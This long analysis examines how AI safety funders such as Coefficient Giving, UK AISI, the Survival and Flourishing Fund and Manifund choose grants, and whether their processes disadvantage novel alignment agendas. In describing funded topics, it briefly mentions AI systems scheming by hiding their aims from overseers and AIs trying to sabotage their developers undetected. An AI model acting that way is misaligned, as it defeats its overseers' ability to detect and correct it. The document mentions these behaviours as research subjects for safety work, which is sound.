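How a funder treats a project after awarding a grant may matter as much as who chose the project. An ordinary grant offers little protection, as Capecchi's gene-targeting project shows. NIH's reviewers had opposed the project, and Capecchi later wrote that without strong data in time, "our NIH funding would have come to an abrupt end". He got the data, and the next set of reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." A scientist less confident of quick results might have followed that advice.

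Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, the three economists who recounted this story, had already compared NIH's approach with a more forgiving one in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They studied biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large US charity that funds people rather than particular projects. HHMI appointments lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment still received money for a period while they adjusted. NIH's standard grants paid for a defined project over three to five years, and a scientist with poor early results could expect trouble at renewal.

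The study compared 73 HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. HHMI support raised the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before the appointment. They moved into new topics more often too. One would expect both more successes and more failures from scientists who had begun to take greater risks.

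The comparison was not randomised. HHMI looks for exceptional scientists, and its selectors may have seen promise that publication records did not show. Its support was also generous, so some of the additional output may have come from the extra money rather than from HHMI's patience.

HHMI used panels of scientists to choose its investigators, so these results did not come from letting one person decide. ARPA-E gives one director great influence over selection but then holds projects to negotiated milestones. A funder could therefore keep its committee and still encourage riskier work by giving scientists longer to succeed. If it instead let one person willing to take risks choose the grants, it could lose much of the benefit by expecting results within a year.

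## How alignment funders decide, and what they say about novelty

Most private money for AI safety comes from one organisation. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave about $400 million in 2025, and that Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, gave about $60 million. For 2026, it projects about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and a little under $800 million from all the other funders for which it has figures, with some money counted twice.

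An unusual proposal's chances therefore depend heavily on how the largest funder's staff choose what to fund. Smaller funders matter because they use different rules and could support an agenda that the largest funder passes over.

### A list of 21 topics

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas. Staff marked their eight favourite areas with a star, and marked three areas with a dagger to show that proposals in them would face a high bar. They advised anyone choosing between topics to avoid those three.

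Most of the starred topics involve experiments on existing language models. They include finding inputs that make a model pursue forbidden goals, and testing whether AIs that wanted to sabotage their developers could get away with it. The topics marked with daggers are more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence".

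Staff called the list "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said it was not a ranking of the most important research. They expected to fund some work outside the list but would give priority to proposals within it. According to *Coefficient Giving*, MATS's page for trainees in its research programme, writing a section of such a call usually involves a long literature review and consulting many outsiders. This process should catch ideas that already have papers and well-connected advocates, but it could easily miss ideas that have neither.

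Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the topics, required applicants with moonshot proposals to have a strong record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback. They also had to argue that their agenda's central problems were tractable and explain how it would deal with scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its overseers. Staff preferred ideas that might compete with current language models in the computing they required, but were willing to consider ideas that required more.

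The guide gives two reasons for the high bar. The first, that the topic "has failed to make clear progress", is a judgement about expected results and could justify a lower score even from an unbiased reviewer. The second is that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". The guide makes the same admission about research into the nature of agency, which it says has attracted more intellectual interest than its tractability deserves.

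Setting a high bar does little to make up for a lack of expertise. Suppose 10 per cent of moonshot proposals are good. If staff cannot tell which, about 10 per cent of those they fund will be good, and being stricter would reduce the number of grants without raising the share that are good. Strictness could still help if staff relied on something they could judge, such as the applicant's record, but that favours established scientists.

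Open Philanthropy also offered moonshot applicants planning grants of three or six months to write a fuller proposal, talk to advisers, find partners and, in rare cases, run a small pilot. This is a better response to uncertainty, because staff can learn more about an idea before risking much money on it. But evaluators who lack the expertise to judge the idea may still lack it six months later, unless the advisers can help.

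The high bar is also hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's reasons for issuing the call. Staff wrote that many current safety techniques would probably fail on AI systems far more capable than people, and that dealing with such systems seemed to require fundamental research. The other topics did include theoretical work, such as estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure (a starred area) and theories of how models generalise (unstarred). But staff wanted theorists to test their claims on real neural networks as early as possible, which would be difficult for a theory about systems that do not yet exist.

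A study of reviewers would miss some of these effects. If a researcher follows the advice and submits a starred project instead of a moonshot, no reviewer rejects the moonshot, and it never enters the records.

### From hits-based giving to a second signature

Open Philanthropy had earlier described a bolder approach. In the 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that a few enormous successes could justify many failed grants. He said the organisation would not insist on strong evidence or a high chance of success, and would not defer to expert opinion. The 2025 call kept some of this approach by welcoming newcomers and offering money to start new organisations. But it asked for a track record and a case for tractability on the topic most likely to produce either a breakthrough or nothing.

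The organisation's leaders still value unusual bets. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger hoped that it would stay willing to fund neglected and "sometimes weird" topics as it grew. He recalled a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, which now trains about 100 researchers at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger chose this example knowing that the grant had succeeded, and the letter gives no count of the speculative grants that failed.

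Berger also wrote that by early 2025 technical AI safety lacked money and talented people but no longer lacked useful research paradigms. Supporters of heterodox agendas would dispute this. If the existing paradigms are good enough, a funder should mostly pay more people to pursue them, and the daggers make sense. But useful paradigms are still scarce if the existing ones will fail on superintelligent systems, which the call treated as a serious possibility.

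Staff decided which proposals to fund, without a panel of outside scorers. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Those who got through sent a research plan and a budget. For a small grant, these and a short video call would probably be enough, while larger grants needed more discussion. The 300-word limit is harder on applicants with unfamiliar ideas, because they can't rely on the reader to fill in what they leave out. But the form took little time to complete, and staff invited some applicants to revise and resubmit.

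Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on the call over five months. According to Berger's letter, the call helped the technical safety team give away $157 million through more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. These totals include grants made outside the call and aren't broken down by topic, so they don't show whether any of the money went to moonshots.

By late 2026 Coefficient Giving had reduced the number of people who must agree to a grant. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that a typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this is a two-stage hierarchy. If each person independently had a 30 per cent chance of backing a good heterodox proposal, both would back it only 9 per cent of the time. A majority of three such people would back it 22 per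 cent of the time.

The two decisions are unlikely to be independent, though, because the approver hears the first person's case. If the approver accepted nine in ten recommendations, the proposal's chance would be 27 per cent, almost as high as with a single grantor. The rule's effect therefore depends mainly on how often the approver refuses.

The organisation has been making much larger grants as well as faster decisions. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It approved an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to help set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that plans to speed up alignment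 theory by partly automating it.

Resolution's grant shows that the largest funder will pay for theory. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that confirmation came six weeks after the initial conversation. Of the total, $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and several leaders of Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. The 2025 call had mentioned singular learning theory in an example project under one of its unmarked topics.

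Neither grant is a good test of openness to outsiders, because Tsimerman and Irving had outstanding records before they asked for money. Reviewers in Gallo and colleagues' survey said a strong record made them more lenient about weaknesses in the methods, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers may be lenient in the same way.

A shortage of grantmakers also makes it harder for small unorthodox projects to get funded. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that a new AI grantmaker would probably award more than $30 million in the first year. That would take 600 grants of $50,000, or about 12 a week. A grantmaker with this much to give away has good reason to favour large organisations, whatever they think of unusual ideas. According to the funder bulletin, most of Coefficient Giving's grants begin with its own research instead of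 an application, so an outsider may also need to get noticed.

### A government programme that scores innovation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used a more conventional process for the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. AISI set the priority research areas, and a coalition of governments, companies and charities helped pay for the grants. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available in total.

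At most one applicant in eight passed the first stage and was shortlisted, but about six in ten of those won a grant. First-stage applicants had up to 500 words for the problem and their approach, and another 500 for deliverables and a timeline. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. If assessors kept close to that timetable with 800 applications, they worked under the kind of pressure that made panels at the engineering company Criscuolo and colleagues studied less willing to fund novelty.

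AISI judged the first-stage applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver. For innovation, it asked for originality that went beyond "incremental improvements to existing work", and applicants had to explain how their project would be novel. Of the funders described here, AISI made the most explicit promise to reward novelty.

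The other criteria could easily cancel that reward. AISI wanted a realistic plan, tangible outputs and an experienced team, all of which are harder to offer for an untried idea. If assessors marked each criterion out of five and added up the marks, a proposal that scored two points higher than a conventional one for innovation, but one point lower each for feasibility, actionability and the team, would finish a point behind. The guidance gives no weights, so assessors may have valued innovation more or less than the other criteria.

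Each shortlisted applicant was then to spend four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor from AISI's network, who could suggest changes to the plan and budget. This may have been particularly useful to people from other fields, whose ideas alignment researchers might otherwise misunderstand. A panel that did not include the applicant's sponsor assessed the final version. AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board took part.

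Members of the coalition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, could also score applications by their own criteria. The guidance does not specify whether each member could fund a proposal that the main panel disliked, which would give unusual work several chances, or could only advise on a shared decision, much like an additional committee member.

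The winning projects come from an unusually wide range of fields, including mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and what those systems should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that proposes explanations and checks them with a component trained to have as little agency as possible.

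A proposal combining economic theory with AI control might count as highly novel by the keyword measures used earlier, and the programme was clearly open to ideas from other disciplines. But AISI chose these three examples to show the range of its awards, and all have eminent leaders, so they are weak evidence of how an unknown researcher with an equally unusual idea would have fared. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that applications came from 42 countries and that the funded projects were in 8 of them. To find out whether AISI rewarded or penalised novelty, researchers would need the rejected applications too.

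When UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it promised to open a second round that summer. In a later notice on *The Alignment Project*, the institute says, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. For now, the alignment programme with the most explicit criterion for innovation is closed.

### Recommenders and a formula

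The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Applicants propose their own projects, although Tallinn publishes priorities for each round. Several recommenders separately give each application a marginal utility function, which is an estimate of how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. They discuss the applications and can change their valuations. Tallinn specifies similar functions for how much to defer to each recommender, and he can adjust the final grants.

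A simplified example shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose three recommenders each have $100,000 to divide between a conventional project and an unusual one:

| Value of each dollar | Conventional project | Unusual project |
|---|---|---|
| First recommender | 10 | 2 |
| Second recommender | 10 | 2 |
| Third recommender | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 8 | 4.7 |

If the recommenders decide separately, the conventional project gets $200,000 and the unusual one $100,000. If the whole $300,000 follows their average valuation, the conventional project gets everything. If Tallinn trusted the third recommender enough to let them direct half the money, the unusual project would get $150,000.

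Averaging does less harm when each extra dollar is less useful to a project than the last. Suppose all three recommenders think a dollar is worth half as much to the conventional project once it has received $200,000. The average value they give that project then falls from 8 to 4, below the unusual project's 4.7, so the last $100,000 goes to the unusual project even under averaging.

The 2025 results of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. SFF had 12 recommenders that year, six in a Main Track and three each in tracks devoted to freedom and fairness. It also calculated what an imaginary recommender would recommend using the average of everyone's valuations. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the grants from each track and from this "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which total $34.33 million.

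The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track or the average. The Freedom Track's three recommenders may have funded an organisation that a committee would have rejected, but a conflict of interest may explain some of the difference, because two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. MIRI may also have received nothing from the average because the Freedom Track had already given so much. SFF offered $1,392,000 of the award as a pledge to match other people's donations, so most of the money depended on MIRI finding other donors.

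The pattern was different for mathematical theories of agency, which received seven awards totalling about $1.7 million, or 5 per cent of the total, including grants to John Wentworth, the Eisenstat Research Program and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. All seven received money from the Freedom Track and from the average, and six also received some from the Main Track, so averaging did not exclude this work. Open Philanthropy had set a high bar for research on the nature of agency, partly because its staff doubted their ability to judge it. SFF had recommenders who knew the subject well, and that probably mattered more than the formula.

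The funder's choice of recommenders also affected where a large amount of money went. SFF had expected each specialised track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but the three Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million and the three Fairness Track recommenders $1.8 million. An applicant whose work appealed to the Freedom Track recommenders was much better off than one whose work appealed only to the Fairness Track recommenders.

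An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally has to win a small early award, called a Speculation Grant, before any recommender sees it. Trusted individuals chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser approve these grants on their own judgement. SFF says that more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Applications without one are rarely evaluated, so this figure does not show what share of applicants succeed at this step, which could exclude many unusual projects or hardly any.

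SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, with recommendations due between September and November. It changes its recommenders every round and tells applicants that new recommenders may have different opinions. A rejected project can therefore reapply to a partly new group, much as it could in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, though it may have to wait a year.

Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026, plans to use the same process four times a year with a shorter application. According to the bulletin, it will probably give about $20 million in 2026.

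### Votes, regrantors and programme directors

The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller awards, usually between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Applicants choose their own topics, and a small, specialised committee of fund managers votes on the applications. The fund's focus on newcomers should suit people with unorthodox ideas and no institution behind them. In summer 2026, however, the bulletin described the fund as in a "transitional period" and warned of delays.

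Manifund comes closest to a pure single-grantor system. It gives budgets to individual regrantors, who choose topics and recipients without needing anyone else to agree on a project's merits. The bulletin reports that Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, worth about $6 million in total, or roughly $26,000 on average. It can pay grantees within days.

Regrantors do not always use this freedom to find projects that others have missed. The larger grants that Manifund lists include $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, $10,000 to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and $20,000 to Compassion in Machine Learning. Forethought, a research organisation, received the most from regrantors in 2025. All four also received money from SFF that year. Such grants may still be useful, especially if they arrive before SFF's, but they are not evidence that regrantors have more unusual tastes. NSF programme officers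 also made little use of their freedom to fund exploratory work without outside review.

The blogger Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants with help from outside donors and volunteer experts. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applications, about 6 per cent, in fields from asteroid detection to famine relief. The donors provided money, and the experts studied and discussed the shortlisted applications and helped settle the final list. Alexander turned down some good ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth. Open Philanthropy's staff gave much the same reason for their high bar on moonshots, so putting an individual in charge instead of an institution does not remove the problem.

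The programme has nevertheless funded at least one alignment idea that would be hard to defend before a committee. Some critics worry that AI models trained on stories about dangerous AI will learn to behave like the AI in them. Alexander had joked that, if they are right, someone could solve alignment by writing thousands of books about well-behaved AI. Aaron Silverbook offered to generate about 5,000 such novels, and ACX Grants gave him $5,000 for computing "on the off chance that this helps". A grant that small is worth making even if the idea has only a tiny chance of success. The next round will probably begin in late 2026 or early 2027.

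At the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a member of the Alignment Project's coalition, programme directors set a programme's goal and select projects that serve it, much as their counterparts at ARPA-E do. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme grew out of a thesis by its first director, David Dalrymple, who wanted to use mathematical proofs to guarantee that AI systems stay within safe limits. Dalrymple did not have to persuade a panel to fund this approach one proposal at a time, because ARIA had already put him in charge of the programme. His discretion as director would not have helped a researcher with a different unorthodox approach.

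### How independent the funders are

The same people appear at several of these funders, so a heterodox project may have fewer separate chances than the number of funders suggests. Tallinn pays for SFF's grants and helped start Lightcone Commons, whose other early donors include Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Oliver Habryka, who announced Lightcone Commons, and Jake Mendel, a programme officer for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, both advised ACX Grants on AI. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, was one of ACX Grants' general evaluators, and Manifund handled the money for ACX Grants.

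Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, and these people may well disagree with one another. Still, the overlap reduces the value of having several funders, as with the correlated readers in the earlier example. If two of these funders reject a researcher, much the same group of people may have made both decisions.

The funders differ more in their rules than in their personnel:

| Funder or programme | Who sets the topics | Who can say yes |
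|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | Staff, with some room for other topics | Staff |
| Coefficient Giving, typical grant in late 2026 | Mostly staff | The investigating grantmaker and one approver |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | AISI | A review panel and the coalition's funders |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Applicants, guided by Tallinn's priorities | Recommenders through a formula, with final adjustments by Tallinn |
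| Long-Term Future Fund | Applicants | Fund managers, by vote |
| Manifund regranting | Each regrantor | Each regrantor |
| ARIA | Programme directors | Programme directors |
| Astral Codex Ten, ACX Grants | Applicants | Alexander, with expert evaluators |

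## What the evidence predicts for heterodox alignment agendas

No published study appears to have tested whether alignment funders mark down novel or unpopular proposals. Predictions about these funders therefore have to rely on evidence from other fields, mainly biomedicine, and on the limited evidence about opinion within alignment.

### How far the biomedical evidence carries over

The reviewers in the medical school experiment all did medical research at one university. Boudreau and colleagues compare the range of expertise among them to the range within a subfield, and did not test reviewers from other disciplines. Alignment funders often need to compare work in economics, mathematics and machine learning, and few people can judge all three. Outsiders were more generous than specialists in the experiment, but a reviewer who cannot follow a proposal at all may reject it.

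Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misread very novel ideas because they apply the rules of an established paradigm, which alignment may not have. AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, calls the field "still-probably-preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not agreed on which questions to ask or what would count as an answer. The lack of a shared paradigm could make reviewers more tolerant of novelty, or each reviewer could judge proposals by the rules of their own school of thought.

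The experiment also hid applicants' names, whereas the alignment field is small enough that reviewers often know the applicants. NIH reviewers also knew who the applicants were. Li found that they favoured work in their own area but were also better at judging it. Familiarity probably helps alignment researchers who share a reviewer's approach and hurts those who do not.

Success is also harder to measure in alignment. NIH's renewal panels rewarded novelty, perhaps because they could already see published results. An alignment researcher can show that a method reduces deception in a current model, but nobody can yet show that it would work on a far more capable one. A theoretical agenda aimed at superintelligence may therefore never reach the point where reviewers can judge it by its results.

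Reviewers' loyalty to their own approach probably matters for older heterodox agendas, while a penalty on novelty may not matter at all. Boudreau and colleagues note that such loyalty has been called "cognitive cronyism", and they found no sign of self-interest in their data. But they measured how close reviewers were to a proposal's topic, which could miss loyalty to an approach, because two scientists who work on the same topic can belong to rival schools.

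AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* has the best evidence on how popular each school is. In 2024 the company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited through posts on two online forums. They thought the most promising work was testing models for dangerous behaviour and studying what happens inside them (interpretability). Methods for controlling or adjusting existing models came next, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and theoretical work came last. The researchers also predicted their colleagues' ratings accurately.

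These respondents may not think like grant reviewers. Most were under 30, and about 60 per cent had worked on alignment for less than two years, though 18 per cent led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio recruited the same way for a companion survey of the effective altruism movement. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, another survey team cited its own much larger samples and said one of the companion survey's main results was overstated. Opinion may also have shifted since 2024.

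In written answers, the alignment researchers described their field as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few people, and worried that it had no objective measure of a project's impact. AE Studio had a language model summarise these answers, so it is hard to know how many respondents held each view.

### A proposal near the shortlist line

Even a modest novelty penalty can matter when funders shortlist few proposals. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of about 800 applications to the Alignment Project, so a proposal had to rank above roughly the 87th percentile. In their 2012 working paper, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that each standard deviation of novelty lowers a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points. Suppose a proposal would rank at the 92nd percentile if reviewers ignored novelty, but is two standard deviations more novel than average. It would fall to the 83rd percentile and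 miss the shortlist by about 35 places.

By the same arithmetic, any equally novel proposal that would otherwise rank between about the 87th and 96th percentiles would lose its place on the shortlist. If equally novel proposals were spread evenly across the top ranks, about seven in ten of those that belonged on the shortlist would miss it.

This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the novelty of the applications to UK AISI, and UK AISI, unlike the medical school, gave explicit credit for innovation. The 4.5-point figure is also an average over all ranks. Scores usually cluster in the middle and thin out near the top, where losing a fraction of a point lowers a proposal by fewer places. If proposals' average scores followed a bell curve, the same penalty would lower this proposal only to about the 86th percentile, just below the line.

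The true penalty could also be much larger, or zero. The 2016 estimate was about three times as large, while reviewers' scores at the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed no penalty.

### If the funder publishes a list of topics

A call that discourages a heterodox agenda will probably receive less than half as many proposals for it as an open call to the same researchers would. About 75 per cent confidence in this prediction seems reasonable. Open Philanthropy advised undecided applicants to avoid three topics, and people who need money have good reason to follow such advice. Ayoubi and colleagues found that scientists with novel papers were more likely than others to apply to a Swiss grant programme, but that programme had asked for breakthrough research.

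A funder could test the prediction by randomly assigning researchers to receive a call for proposals with or without a topic list. If the list reduced heterodox proposals by less than half, the prediction would be wrong.

The test could fail because researchers already know what funders like. Respondents to AE Studio's survey knew which approaches their colleagues thought least promising, so they might hold back unpopular proposals even without a list of topics. Applicants can also relabel their work as something more popular. A mathematician who wants to study how neural networks learn could describe the project as interpretability. Anyone running the test would have to classify proposals by their content, not by the topic applicants selected.

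### If several reviewers score the proposal

Reviewers from rival schools will probably give a heterodox proposal lower scores than equally expert reviewers who share its approach would. Li's results and the clear ranking of approaches in AE Studio's survey both support this prediction, and justify about 75 per cent confidence in it.

A separate penalty for novelty is much less certain, with a probability of perhaps 55 per cent. Funders' records conflict, and more than 55 per cent of the alignment researchers surveyed wanted their field to draw on more disciplines. Reviewers who share that view may welcome the unfamiliar combinations of topics that a keyword measure would count as novel.

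A funder could test both predictions by asking reviewers which approaches they favour, assigning them to proposals at random and having outsiders measure each proposal's novelty from its text. The medical school experiment gives a reason to expect the first prediction to fail, because the specialists closest to a proposal gave it the lowest scores. If alignment researchers behave the same way, an agenda's own supporters will be its strictest reviewers. They may behave differently because the medical reviewers did not know who had applied and had no school to defend, but no one has tested this.

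UK AISI's reviewers funded one prominent heterodox project, Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero. LawZero (2025) describes it as a system that mainly learns to understand the world instead of acting in it, whereas the leading AI companies are building agents. This shows that review panels can fund heterodox work, but Bengio is the most-cited AI researcher in the world, and reviewers tend to be lenient towards applicants with strong records. A better test would compare how often equally little-known applicants reached the shortlist with heterodox and with conventional proposals.

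### If one grantor decides

Replacing a committee with one grantor from the same field will probably change the share of money for heterodox work by only a few percentage points on average, but the share will vary much more from one grantor to the next. The evidence supports about 65 per cent confidence in this.

People with discretion often use it cautiously, as NSF's programme officers did with exploratory grants. Even ARPA-E's bolder directors showed no detectable preference for proposals that reviewers had called novel. In AE Studio's survey, fewer than 15 per cent of alignment researchers had a strongly risk-taking temperament, so a grantor chosen from the field will probably not be especially bold. (Temperament may matter little anyway, since openness to experience did not predict reviewers' scores in Gallo and Schmaling's experiment.)

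A funder could test this prediction by giving the same applications to a committee and to a dozen grantors working separately. If most of the grantors gave heterodox work a much larger share of their funding than the committee did, the prediction would be wrong.

Funders do not choose grantmakers at random, though. A funder that wants to support an unpopular agenda can appoint someone who believes in it, as ARIA did with David Dalrymple. That could greatly increase the agenda's funding, but the important decision would then be whom to appoint.

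### If many grantors can each say yes

A group of independent grantors will probably fund more distinct heterodox agendas than a committee with the same budget. This is the safest of these predictions, at about 80 per cent, provided that the grantors come from different schools. Suppose that one in ten potential grantors would back a particular agenda:

| Who must approve | Chance that the agenda wins a grant |
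|---|---|
| Majority of three | 3% |
| One grantor | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% |
| Any one of ten | 65% |

Ten grantors who rely on the same friends for advice may be equivalent to only about three independent ones, which would make the chance 27 per cent. This overlap is a practical concern because several of Manifund's larger regrants went to organisations that SFF also funded. The prediction would be wrong if, over several rounds, regrantors funded no more heterodox agendas per million dollars than a committee did.

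The evidence justifies at most about 40 per cent confidence that this would produce better research. Many independent grantors also fund many more bad proposals, and Wang's study of conference papers found that having a lone supporter had no detectable predictive value beyond the average score.

Bad grants may also do more harm in alignment than in most of science. Researchers who applied through Manifund to study developmental interpretability acknowledged that their work could inadvertently speed up AI capabilities. They thought the risk was quite low for the next year but were less confident about later, and they planned to assess it confidentially. If any one of ten grantors can approve a project like this, it can be funded even if the other nine think it is too dangerous. A funder could let a single grantor judge scientific merit and still require a second opinion on hazards.

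### AE Studio's case for neglected approaches

Even if all these predictions are right, they don't establish that heterodox agendas deserve more money. AE Studio argues that such agendas do deserve more, because researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches to alignment. Today's popular methods may be local maxima, better than similar methods but worse than something very different that nobody has tried. AE Studio therefore wants the field to take "many shots on goal".

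One of AE Studio's suggestions is to work out how the brain produces empathy and other social behaviour, then build similar mechanisms into AI. Another is to train models on signals recorded from people's brains. AE Studio suspects that alignment researchers neglect such ideas partly because most of them trained in mathematics or computer science and know little about cognitive science. It accepts that many of its suggestions may be mistaken.

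The strength of the argument depends on how likely each agenda is to work. If 20 neglected agendas each had a 2 per cent chance of solving a central problem, and their chances were unrelated, the chance of at least one success would be 33 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it would be only 2 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The chances may also be related, since every agenda that needs ten years will fail if superintelligence arrives in five.

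AE Studio also points to its survey. Respondents generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed before AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and that existing agendas did not cover the plausible approaches well. AE Studio now says fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem in time.

This is good evidence of dissatisfaction, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative. The same respondents rated theoretical work the least promising, and AE Studio says its own neglected approaches would probably fall into that category. A researcher can consistently believe that the field needs new ideas and that these are the wrong ones. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer interpretability and testing because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige. That might be true, but easily measured progress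 is also a legitimate reason to prefer a line of research.

### The case for tractable work

Funders may reject most heterodox agendas because most of them are bad. Open Philanthropy's staff said the moonshot topic had failed to make clear progress. If only one heterodox proposal in ten is good, a committee that rejects all ten is right nine times, although the one mistake could be serious. Defenders of committees only have to show that reviewers' bias is small compared with the real differences in quality.

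Short timelines are another argument for funding tractable projects. A funder who expects superintelligence within a few years has little reason to start a programme that needs a decade of theory. Tractable projects can at least produce something developers can use in time.

Prosaic alignment means making current kinds of AI safe with practical methods. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, does not expect these methods to work on superintelligence, but thinks they could keep AI safe enough until a later model can solve the theoretical problem of alignment. People have worked on that problem for years without coming close to a solution, while AI aligned only with prosaic methods has proved the Riemann hypothesis. On this view, today's theorists should focus on breaking alignment down into mathematical questions that a stronger model could answer.

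An AI's solution to alignment would be hard to check. Mathematicians can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they know exactly what it states. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for a superintelligent AI to be aligned, so a model could prove a theorem correctly and still leave the real problem unsolved. Halberstadt wants people to verify the AI's solution. Somebody has to know enough to do that, which is a reason to keep funding some theorists now.

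AI is already taking over some of the tractable alignment research. Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger. If AI can do research whose results are easy to measure, money for human researchers may be more useful for questions whose answers are hard to judge. Reviewers will also find proposals on those questions the hardest to assess.

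Some critics think prosaic alignment is harmful. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) summarises their view that it helps companies release stronger models sooner without making superintelligence safer. They also think it may prevent a "warning shot", a failure alarming enough to persuade people to pause AI research. If the critics are right, a committee that funds the most tractable proposals may be taking a larger risk than it realises.

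Short timelines therefore favour tractable work only if it has a reasonable chance of helping with the systems that matter. They are a strong reason to spend most of the money on methods developers can use soon, but a weaker reason to spend nothing on alternatives, because estimates of the time left could easily be wrong by several years.

### Who first paid for three agendas

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially during sudden changes called phase transitions. In 2023, its founders asked for money on Manifund to spend six months finding out whether the agenda was viable. They had sent similar requests to two other funders, SFF and Lightspeed, but had no other funding for the project. They were already somewhat known, having run a conference with about 40 people in person and 140 online, and one of them, Daniel Murfet,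 had published dozens of papers in related fields.

Timaeus said in a later application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that the Manifund-supported research had validated the approach. Applicants for more money have a reason to say this, but other funders were eventually persuaded. By 2026 Coefficient Giving was backing Resolution, which several of Timaeus' leaders had helped found.

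Scientist AI began with far more money. LawZero's early donors included Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported $30 million in backing when LawZero launched in June 2025, and LawZero later put the total at over $35 million. By January 2026 its backers also included the Gates Foundation, according to Fortune (2026). UK AISI announced its grant the following month, so UK AISI's reviewers were judging a project that several large donors had already supported. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety, was one of the first donors, which shows that a heterodox agenda can sometimes get support from a major funder early on.

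AE Studio initially paid for its own unconventional research. In 2016 it set out to use the profits from its consulting business to develop brain-computer interfaces, which it hoped would eventually help people solve alignment. It says that others considered the plan highly idiosyncratic. When it later expanded into alignment research directly, it had about 150 staff and did not need a grant committee's approval. It now describes its alignment team as "independent and grant-funded", so it too later received outside funding.

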